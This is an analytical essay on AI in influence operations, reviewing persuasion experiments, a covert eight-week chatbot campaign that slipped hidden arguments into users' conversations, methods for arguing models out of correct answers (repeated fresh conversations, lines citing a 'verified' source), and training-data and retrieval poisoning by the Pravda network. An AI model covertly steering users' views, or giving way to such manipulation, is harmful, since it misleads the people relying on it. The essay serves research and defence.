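The last row may underrate chatbots, because a person who chooses to start a conversation is probably paying more attention than one who is waiting for a video. But the order reverses once advertisements keep more than about 2 per cent of their survey effect. This experiment gives little reason to think that chatbots persuade people more cheaply than ordinary advertising does.

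### Larger effects in conversation

Newer experiments suggest that AI can raise the average persuasive effect. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

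Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 per cent. An operator who uses AI only to write more posts therefore misses much of its ability to persuade.

The operator also doesn't need the best model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, then used it to choose from at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, though CSET and others had expected it to be a great advantage.

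Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence was the most effective persuasion strategy the researchers compared, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the models less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this instruction, against 78 per cent under the others. A propagandist may have no reason to worry about this inaccuracy, although a company that sells chatbots does.

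This probably explains why Chen and colleagues found no advantage for AI. They instructed the chatbot to listen, show compassion and build rapport, and it wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation. In the *Science* study, a similar approach based on sympathetic doorstep canvassing was less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

### AI against professional persuaders

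*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions. The table gives the effects on agreement, in points on a 0–100 scale, relative to people who chatted about a non-political topic.

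| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
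| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and people were very bad at noticing which claims were false.

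In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with AI for real donations. After the conversation, each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI about 21 pence more.

AI has a cost advantage over human canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues paid canvassers £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in wages. That rate was a research incentive, far above an ordinary wage, but a model can hold the conversation for pence, so it would still be cheaper than a canvasser on ordinary pay. The researchers also paid the listeners about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes, which becomes the main expense once AI replaces the canvasser.

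The effects also faded. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the 2026 policy experiments again after five to ten months. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The first of Gerasimov's six stages, covert origin, can last for years, so an operator would have to persuade the same people repeatedly, paying for their attention each time. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

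### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot that resembled the commercial products and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

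For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. When a conversation touched on jobs, money or a similar subject, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the user's view of the policy. Another 1,106 people used an unmodified version. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified version, then had one conversation during the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

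The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion on a three-question index by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the hidden argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The hidden campaign had trouble reaching people. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, which raised the figure to 60 per cent by the end. The chatbot brought up basic income in 3.4 per cent of conversations.

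Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for hidden arguments received more than twice as many of them as users with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 from the chatbot that argued openly.

The hidden campaign also had a drawback that the formula leaves out. Users in that group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this would lose some of its customers' goodwill for a very small change in opinion.

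### A worked example

The 1-point and 21-point effects are changes in the percentage of people on the side the chatbot argued for. Velez and colleagues asked about a payment of $1,500 a month and counted support as a vote for it and any other answer as a vote against it. With these effects, the cost formula gives the cost per additional person on the chatbot's side.

If the same share of both effects lasts, the two methods cost the same per person when:

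price of open conversation ÷ 0.21 = price of covert programme ÷ 0.01

An open conversation can therefore cost 21 times as much per participant as the whole eight-week programme and still be as cost-effective. Every price in this table is assumed.

| Assumed price of the covert programme, per participant | Cost per additional person | Highest price at which an open conversation matches it |
|---|---|---|
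| $0.05 | $5 | $1.05 |
| $0.50 | $50 | $10.50 |
| $5.00 | $500 | $105 |

Chen and colleagues' unpaid Meta conversations cost $3.68 each, which gives a rough market price for comparison. If those conversations had the full 21-point effect, which is another assumption, each additional person persuaded would cost about $17.50. That is cheaper than the covert programme in the last two rows, but not in the first.

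The first row describes a company that already runs a popular chatbot, so it needs little more than a paragraph of instructions to run a hidden campaign. An outside operator would have to build a chatbot and attract people to it for months, which would probably cost far more than $5 per person. The open conversation is better value for such an operator, provided people agree to have it.

The multiple of 21 is imprecise. The yes-or-no coding was added to the analysis later, and the 1-point effect is not distinguishable from zero (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points). If the effect were at the top of that range, the multiple would be about 6, and if it were zero, no price would make the covert programme worthwhile. The three-question index is more precise and gives a multiple of about 10.

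How much of the effect lasts is also uncertain. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. They measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, when it was probably at its largest. If 40 per cent of that effect lasted a month, roughly as in the *Science* study, and the covert effect did not fade, the multiple would fall from 21 to 8.4.

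### Scarce attention and scarce trust

Many political scientists think campaigns have limited effects because people ignore most political messages and resist most of those they notice. On this view, campaigners are held back by a lack of attention and trust rather than a lack of text, so a machine that produces more text would not remove the main obstacles to changing opinions.

Russia's attempt to influence the 2016 American election is the best-known case from before generative AI. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. They estimated that the Russian accounts had potentially reached 32 million people in the United States. But 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and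 the most exposed group was strong Republicans, who needed little persuasion to vote for Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, an average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. Their study was not an experiment, so it cannot prove that the posts had no effect, and it covers only Twitter. It does show that a campaign's actual audience can be tiny even when its nominal audience is enormous. Ten times as many posts from the same accounts would mostly have reached the same Republicans.

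The evidence on AI supports the limited-effects view on attention. Chen and colleagues spent almost all of their budget on finding people to talk to. Velez and colleagues found that about 0.7 per cent of conversations on their platform were about the 2026 midterm elections, even as they approached. Hackenburg and colleagues say in both of their studies that long political conversations may be hard to bring about when nobody pays for them.

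The evidence on trust is weaker. People who trusted Velez and colleagues' chatbot seemed to change their opinions slightly more than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. Strangers also changed their minds in conversations full of claims they could not check. Distrust may keep people from starting a conversation, but it seems to do little to protect them from persuasion once they are in one.

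### Close elections, small groups and confusion

People who think AI makes influence cheaper can accept most of this and still argue that average effects are the wrong measure. A very small effect can decide a close election. Some campaigns need to persuade only a few people, and others do not aim to change opinions at all.

Velez and colleagues concede that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 percentage points in 2016. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a net switch by 0.385 per cent of voters would have erased his lead. If the covert programme's 1-point effect applied to the choice of candidate, about 39 per cent of voters would have had to use the chatbot to cause that switch. With the open conversation's 21-point effect, 1.8 per cent would have been enough.

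An operator relying on advertisements would struggle to bring 1.8 per cent of a state's voters into a conversation. When Chen and colleagues offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages, fewer than one in a hundred. At that rate, the operator would have to show the advertisement to about twice as many people as the state has voters. The effect would probably be smaller too, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect less movement in a prominent election. The argument from close elections is therefore strongest for a company whose chatbot a large share of voters already use, and much weaker for a foreign government buying advertisements.

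The argument that AI helps is stronger for small groups. If a campaign targets fifty officials, or a few hundred people who might join a violent protest, its average effect on a population is irrelevant. The concentration of exposure that Eady and colleagues found would then be useful to the operator, because the people who see the most are already sympathetic and need only encouragement to act. AI could give each of them hours of patient conversation in their own language.

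Experiments have tested only mild versions of that push. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the *Science* study, reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI persuaded participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The effects were sizeable, but success at changing attitudes did not predict success at changing behaviour. Eight strategies designed to prompt action all did better than the one that worked best on opinions. Opinion polls may therefore be of little use to an operator who wants to turn Gerasimov's "protest potential" into protest, or to anyone trying to measure the danger. Signing a petition is also far less risky than facing riot police. For the smallest groups, the price of text was never an obstacle, since a state could always afford to pay a few people to write to fifty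 officials.

Cheap text is best suited to spreading confusion. An operator who only wants to crowd out reliable information, or make people doubt all of it, doesn't need any single article to be believable. The operator needs volume, so content may be the largest cost. A survey of opinions about basic income or immigration would miss this effect. But people who make this argument have to name another outcome in advance, such as the share of citizens who say they cannot tell which reports are true. Otherwise they can describe any campaign that changed nobody's mind as a success at spreading confusion.

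Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's 2016 influence campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so make them doubt the election. If so, American journalists and politicians spread the most damaging message nationwide at no cost to Russia, and cheaper posts would have made very little difference.

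## Whether AI systems can be demoralised or persuaded

The people these campaigns target now ask chatbots many of their questions, and some let AI agents search, sort and buy for them. An influence operation may therefore reach an AI system before, or instead of, a person. Gerasimov and Bērziņš wrote about soldiers and civilians, whom an attacker can frighten, exhaust, divide or bribe. If the audience includes AI systems, the attacker needs to know whether they have anything like morale to lower and, if not, what other weaknesses they have.

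### Six assumptions about people

The phased model relies especially on six human traits. For each, an AI system may have nothing comparable, may behave similarly for different reasons, or may have a different weakness instead.

| Human trait | Closest thing in an AI system | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Angry or emotional messages sometimes change an answer, but the system has no life or freedom to lose | Similar behaviour only |
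| Fatigue | Answers can waver during a long conversation, but a new conversation starts clean | Similar behaviour only |
| Loyalty to a group | Appeals to belonging change some models' answers, in no consistent direction | Similar behaviour only |
| Distrust of leaders | No grievances build up; models tend to trust named authorities too much | A different weakness |
| Taking bribes | None, because the system owns nothing | Nothing corresponds |
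| Discontent that spreads by contact | Separate copies do not talk to one another, but they share the same faults | A different weakness |

Bribery is the clearest case where the phased model fails to transfer to AI systems. In the third of Bērziņš's eight phases, the attacker bribes officials and officers. An officer takes a bribe because he has debts, a family or expensive tastes, but a language model has no use for money. An AI agent may handle money, but that money belongs to whoever runs the agent. Bribery could still work on the people who run an AI system.

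It is less clear whether fear works on AI systems. A threat works on a soldier because he has something to lose. An AI model does not, but threatening text may still change its output, probably because the model learned from human writing, in which people often give way to threats.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports the closest result to low morale in a machine. Researchers trained small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on first-person reactions, which made them more likely to stop when told they were wrong and more likely to expect bad treatment. Their factual accuracy fell by too little to rule out chance, so the change was in their behaviour, not their knowledge. The effect came from training, not from conversation with a user, so an enemy who wanted it would have to alter the model itself, for instance by getting text into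 its training data.

### Correct answers under pressure

An enemy who can only talk to a model can still try to argue it out of a correct answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine models that work through a problem before answering, using 700 multiple-choice questions on 39 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up in the same conversation with eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise, a claim that most people disagreed, and a specific wrong answer.

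| Model | Correct first answers it abandoned at least once | Average accuracy over the eight challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6% | 98.9% |
| Grok-3 | 7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 14% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 20% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 52% | 86.3% |

Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, with 95 per cent of its first answers correct, but wavered the most afterwards, so knowledge and steadiness are evidently separate. In every model, the most common pattern was to give wrong answers for two or more rounds and then return to the correct one, which is not how a demoralised garrison behaves. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors.

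Li and colleagues sorted the failures under labels that could also describe tired troops: self-doubt, social conformity, emotional susceptibility and "reasoning fatigue". They count fatigue from conversations in which the answer switches back and forth, and the number of fatigue cases equals the number of such conversations for all nine models. "Fatigue" is therefore another name for switching, and the study has no separate evidence that the models' reasoning deteriorated from prolonged effort.

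Smaller and older models did much worse. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six of them on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hateful posts. Over four turns, a persuader used repetition, logic, claims of credibility or emotional appeals. After each turn, the researchers asked the question again separately, to catch models that politely rejected the argument but then changed their answer.

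The study's robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of answers that went from right to wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored 84 on general facts but only 43 on medicine. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored 4 on general facts and 2 on medicine, and most of its answer changes came on the first turn. Larger models were not always more robust. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 49, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 33. Retraining on examples of persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's score to nearly 99 but left the Llama models below 14.

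Huang and colleagues also tested something like group loyalty by adding a note that presented the persuader as "one of us". This made three of the six models less resistant in all three subject areas and the other three more resistant, though some differences were tiny. Presenting the persuader as a supervisor worked better, lowering resistance in all three areas for four of the six models.

Confidence also seems to work differently in models than conviction does in humans. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the probabilities behind the models' answers averaged 93.5 per cent and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A commander can steady troops by reminding them what they are sure of, but Huang and colleagues found that models gave way sooner when they had to state how confident they were.

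### Trust in a named source

In the nine-model study, a user's claim to be an expert was the weakest form of pressure, but a claim about a source can be persuasive. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added one line attributing a particular wrong answer to a verified source. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, that line overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers the model had otherwise got right.

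Among the lines that endorsed a wrong answer, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers in every open-weight model and a "verified" source changed the most. A factual note with no endorsement changed almost none. In most of the models, the source also had more effect than a user who claimed expertise and gave the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS shows how much vulnerability to sustained argument can differ from vulnerability to a single line. Its 120-billion-parameter version abandoned only 5 per cent of its answers over eight rounds of argument, whereas its 20-billion-parameter version was one of seven models that a single line overturned at least 45 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough because the model sizes and questions differed.

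In three of the open-weight models, Kumar and Chopra also removed the pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement. This cut agreement with a wrong source by 65 to 80 percentage points but had a much smaller effect on agreement with a wrong user. Training a model to disagree with users who are wrong may therefore do little to reduce its deference to sources.

Whether this deference is a fault is debatable. A model that ignored reliable sources would be useless, and a sensible person might also defer to a reference book on a point of trivia. But the models' only evidence of verification was the word itself, which anyone can type.

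*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that, in several languages, models object less to a false statement credited to a textbook than to one credited to a friend. They also let errors pass that they can identify when asked to check. When they do object, they often mix the correction with agreement, so a reader may miss it. Attackers who want to mislead people try to destroy their trust in institutions, but to mislead a model they would do better to leave that trust intact and borrow an institution's name.

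### Ukrainian and Russian models

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, found that a model adapted for Ukrainians accepted Russian propaganda and one adapted for Russians rejected it. One might expect the opposite, because Crimea's large ethnic Russian population helped Russia in 2014.

The researchers compared four open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 and three that other developers had built from it. Lapa and MamayLM are for Ukrainian users, and Saiga is for Russian users. The researchers asked each model in English, Ukrainian and Russian about ten disputed subjects, including Crimea, the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people", and the denial of atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. Each model had to divide 100 per cent between the factual position and the Russian one, once after a long analysis and once after a short, casual answer.

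In Russian, after the long analysis, Lapa gave the factual position an average of 50.5 per cent, compared with 70 for Gemma, 77.5 for MamayLM and 78 for Saiga. Lapa was also 9.5 points below the four-model average in English and 12 below it in Ukrainian, but the gap was widest in Russian. The scores differed most on whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime" in need of "denazification". Lapa gave the factual position 30 per cent and Saiga 95, although both answers listed much the same facts. Saiga's answer labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as respectable history.

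Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's training material contained little political argument, while Saiga's included Russian writing that rebutted these claims, but this is a guess because they did not examine the training data. Extensive documentation of a topic did seem to help. All four models gave the factual position on Crimea exactly 75 per cent of the time in Russian, and even Lapa stayed at 60 per cent or above on atrocity denial.

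The ranking may be fragile. The researchers ran every question five times, but with randomness switched off, so the identical results add no information. Each combination of model, language and style was tested on ten questions, each worded only one way. Style alone could make a large difference. On the "one people" question in Russian, Gemma gave the factual position 35 per cent after a long analysis that called the evidence for it stronger, and 75 per cent after a casual answer. Nobody argued with the models, so the study measures their starting positions, not how far an opponent could move them. It still undermines the idea that a model using a nation's language will also favour that nation's side.

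### One model and one citizen

If propaganda shifts support by 5 percentage points, about 5 more people in every 100 take the propagandist's side. They may hold the new opinion for weeks and pass it on to friends. A 5 per cent failure rate in a language model could mean it gets the same 5 questions in 100 wrong for every user, or it gets any question wrong one time in 20.

The change also usually lasts for only one conversation, because a conversation does not alter the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. If an operator talks a chatbot into a false answer, the next user still starts afresh. The exceptions are chatbots and agents that keep notes between conversations, where a false claim could stay in the notes and influence later answers.

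Starting a new conversation also helps the attacker. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, tried to make DeepSeek-Chat give a specific false answer about each of 50 facts. Each fact got up to eight attempts, all in separate conversations, so the model had no record of earlier refusals. Depending on the method, the model gave the false answer at least once for between 90 and 96 per cent of the facts. The simplest method, which did not draw on earlier attempts, worked best. In one case, the model answered "Islam" on the fifth attempt when asked about the religion of Christian worship.

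A high total over eight attempts does not require a high chance on each. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − p)⁸

This reaches 96 per cent when p is only about 33 per cent. A person who had refused seven times would remember the argument and probably the stranger making it. Cai thinks a model's earlier refusals also protect it within a conversation, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. That is plausible but untested here, since every method in the study used fresh conversations. The study was also small, and DeepSeek-Chat served as attacker, target and judge.

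Copies of a model also share its faults. A wording that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the others, including the copies used by a newspaper and a ministry. No message works on every citizen, because citizens differ in knowledge, temperament and experience. The same weakness is already in every copy, so discontent does not have to spread from one to another. For the same reason, a developer may be able to correct every copy at once.

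A thousand conversations with one model are more like a thousand interviews with one person than an opinion poll. They can show how consistently that model behaves, but researchers need to test many different models to learn how AI systems behave in general. Even among the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, results ranged from 5 to 52 per cent.

### Simulated populations

*IO Factory*, the simulated ten-phase campaign, takes place in a society of AI agents. Olejnik and colleagues created 10,000 artificial civilians, each with a persona, an account and a place in a network of followers. They ran the simulation once with 1,000 AI operators trying to change opinion and once without them. The run without operators is a matched baseline with the same civilians, platform and rules, so it measures how much opinion would have drifted anyway. The researchers repeated each pair of runs 13 times.

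They call their measure of influence directional lift:

lift = direction × (average change with operators − average change without them)

The direction is +1 if the campaign is meant to raise the opinion and −1 if it is meant to lower it. If trust in Russia, on a scale from 0 to 10, rises by 0.20 with the operators and by 0.07 without them, the lift is 0.13.

The actual lifts were 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for support for eating insects and 0.336 for a campaign to lower trust in public institutions. All three were statistically significant, but this means only that the simulation gives similar results when rerun, not that the simulated civilians behave like people.

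The civilians do not make up their own minds. A language model reads each post that a civilian encounters and scores it, and a fixed rule then moves the civilian's opinion:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition × update rate × direction × the scorer's confidence

The researchers chose the update rate and the form of the rule before the runs began. Doubling the update rate would probably have roughly doubled the lift, with no change in the propaganda. The size of the lift therefore depends partly on their settings and cannot serve as a forecast.

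The campaign against institutions produced more recorded encounters with relevant posts than the one for Russia, about 597,000 against 495,000, and 90 per cent of those encounters changed an opinion score, against 34 per cent for Russia. These steps explain the difference in the simulation, but it does not show whether people would react in the same way, so the three lifts do not establish that trust in institutions is easier to destroy than trust in Russia is to build.

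The rule also has no term for fear, exhaustion or money, and the civilians don't belong to a military unit they could desert. *IO Factory* simulates opinion but not the other parts of morale.

A simulation like this is more useful for questions about mechanics, such as whether a detection method would pick up a thousand coordinated accounts, or how much a campaign depends on what the platform displays. It can also measure reach separately from effect. About half the civilians had some contact with an operator. Opinions on trusting Russia and eating insects had nearly equal lifts, although 2.9 per cent of civilians' posts concerned trust in Russia and 1.0 per cent concerned eating insects.

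Before the simulation could be used to estimate the size of effects on people, it would have to reproduce results that its designers did not use to set it up. The eight-week experiment with hidden arguments about basic income would be a good test, because the real participants' views hardly changed and a simulated population might easily react more.

### Reflexive control applied to machines

Reflexive control seems a better fit for machines than demoralisation, because it works on the information a target reasons from rather than on the will to resist. Some Russian officers thought so long before chatbots. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, writes that the principle applies to both human and computer decision-makers. He describes a 1995 article by a Colonel S. Leonenko, who wanted to use it against reconnaissance and weapons guidance systems as well as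 people. Leonenko called such systems "impassive", since they do not react to what moves a person. Yugoslav forces later deceived such systems in Kosovo, where NATO fired at decoys that its sensors had identified as real targets.

Leonenko also described a "filter", the set of concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to separate true data from false. The main task of reflexive control is to find the filter's weak link. Deference to a "verified" source looks very much like a weak link, because the attacker only has to label a false premise as verified.

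Reflexive control depends on knowledge of the opponent, which may also be easier to get when the opponent is a machine. Thomas (2019) notes in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* that, against people, this knowledge can extend to psychological profiles of individual officers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download a copy and observe how it responds, rather than infer its responses from a profile. That advantage shrinks if the attacker does not know which model the target uses, what instructions the model has or what other information it will see.

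There are good objections to the idea. In practice, reflexive control has often relied on emotion. Major General M. D. Ionov, another of the Russian theorists whom Thomas discusses, listed four methods:

- The attacker applies pressure through threats, shows of force and ruthless acts.
- He presents false information about the situation.
- He interferes with the procedure by which the enemy makes decisions.
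- He changes the time the enemy has to decide, for instance by attacking unexpectedly.

False information and interference with a procedure carry over to machines fairly easily. Threats and surprise carry over less easily, because threats depend on fear and surprise works largely because people make poor decisions in a hurry. One of Thomas's main examples depends on a target who fears for his life, and an AI system would have no life to fear for. In October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying Russia's parliament building, the security services reportedly broadcast a fake conversation in which two senior officers discussed storming it and killing the speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes Khasbulatov and another leader appeared on the balcony and urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

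Reflexive control may also lose its meaning when applied to machines, because its definition requires the opponent to choose freely. If any false input to any device counts, then so does holding a match to a thermostat to turn off the heating. The journal article *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations* offers some support for the broad use, since its abstract describes the Russian understanding of information as covering both technical data and what people think. But the broader the term becomes, the less it adds to "deception". It is most useful for an AI agent that weighs several pieces of evidence before it acts, because the attacker then has to work out how the agent will weigh them.

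Leonenko himself saw that computers could help either side. A computer can compare reports quickly enough to expose a trick that would fool a busy officer, but it lacks the intuition that might make the officer suspicious of a report that fits too well. The experiments do not show which effect is larger. Kumar and Chopra gave the model the false claim directly and asked it trivia questions. They did not test whether an agent would find the claim for itself or what it would do next. An agent that checked several independent sources might well catch the error.

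Reflexive control is still the better description of how an attacker could exploit an AI system, because its central step does not depend on emotion. But the rest of the phased model does not transfer. An attacker targeting people might begin months or years before a crisis, because fear, fatigue and distrust take time to build. A system that starts each conversation afresh does not accumulate that pressure. The attacker instead prepares by studying the system and planting a false claim, which only has to be present when the system makes its decision.

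## How false claims reach people through chatbots

A false claim that misleads an AI system can also mislead the person who asked it a question. In Gerasimov's six stages and Bērziņš's eight phases, the attacker targets people through the media, bribes, threats or false orders. Neither scheme covers a web page that hardly anyone reads but that a chatbot finds and summarises for a user. The user has asked for the summary and may never look at the page.

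### Retrieval and training

When someone asks a chatbot about a recent event, it searches the web for relevant pages, a step called retrieval, then reads some of them and writes a summary, usually with links. A false page can affect the answer as soon as the search engine lists it, which may take only hours. The company that runs the chatbot can also respond quickly, by blocking the site or switching off AI answers to that question. Microsoft's Bing, for example, no longer produces AI summaries for the questions it failed in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

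False claims take much longer to reach people through training than through search. A developer gathers a huge number of pages, filters them and trains a model on what remains, so a false page may have no effect for months or years. After that, the model may repeat the claim without searching. Training-data poisoning means placing text where a developer will use it to train a model, in order to change how the model behaves.

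A false claim that a model learned in training is also harder to correct. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a developer can fix a model that has learned harmful text only by retraining it from scratch, at great expense. That is probably too strong, since developers can give a finished model further training, and a chatbot that searches may find a correction. But the developer first has to notice the problem, and an answer from the model's memory comes with no link showing its source.

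### A fake video in the Texas Senate race

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, appeared on X. In it, a man who said he was Talarico's former student falsely accused him of misconduct. On 21 October, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real former student said he was not the man in the video.

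*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by MPR News, gives evidence about the video's origin. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, said AI had probably generated the video. Darren Linvill of Clemson University thought the Russian operation Storm-1516 had probably made it, because the accounts that shared it had also shared Storm-1516's earlier material. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, also linked the video to Storm-1516. The US cybersecurity agency, which publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond to the Associated Press, so the attribution depends on outside researchers.

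By the following morning, AI tools were repeating the accusation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt describes tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. When its staff asked if anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, the chatbots Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the invented accusation. So did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, which cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

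The chatbots almost certainly found the claim by searching. Brandt writes that language models "absorbed" it, but less than a day had passed, which is far too short for training. The question also made a misleading answer easy to give, because somebody had accused Talarico once the video was online, and a chatbot only had to leave out that the accuser was an impostor. Very few web pages would have included this fact that morning.

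More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day. X suspended the account that posted it, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards in September for the midterm elections, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete". Neither company replied when NewsGuard asked for comment.

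The 850,000 views were of the video on X. There is no public count of the people who asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning, so the case is good evidence of how fast this route can work but doesn't show how many people it reaches. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. Brandt thinks it may have benefited from them by accident.

### The Pravda network

The argument that Russia feeds chatbots deliberately rests mainly on the Pravda network. Its websites look like news sites for particular countries, languages or institutions, but they only copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites. By 2026 there were nearly 300, according to Decode39, an Italian news site.

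The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles a year. It counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours and scaled up the average. The estimate is rough, because one Serbian-language site supplied over half of the sample, but it is probably too low. The site aimed at the United States was not in the sample, and it published 3,474 articles in two days, more than all ten sampled sites combined.

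The group found the sites unpleasant to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. It therefore suspected that someone had built the network to flood language models with pro-Russian text, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". It also considered simpler motives, such as saturating the web or making a claim seem true by repeating it from many apparent sources. Bad formatting is weak evidence for any of these motives, because cheap automated websites are often badly formatted.

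*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, telling a round table there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This remark is better evidence of intent. It shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but does not establish that the people behind the Pravda network were acting on it.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories as fact about a third of the time, often with links to the network's sites. NewsGuard editor McKenzie Sadeghi gives the example of Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish F-16 instructor killed by a Russian missile in Ukraine. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Before the hoax, the name had been linked only to an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to America, so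 a search for the instructor found little except the hoax.

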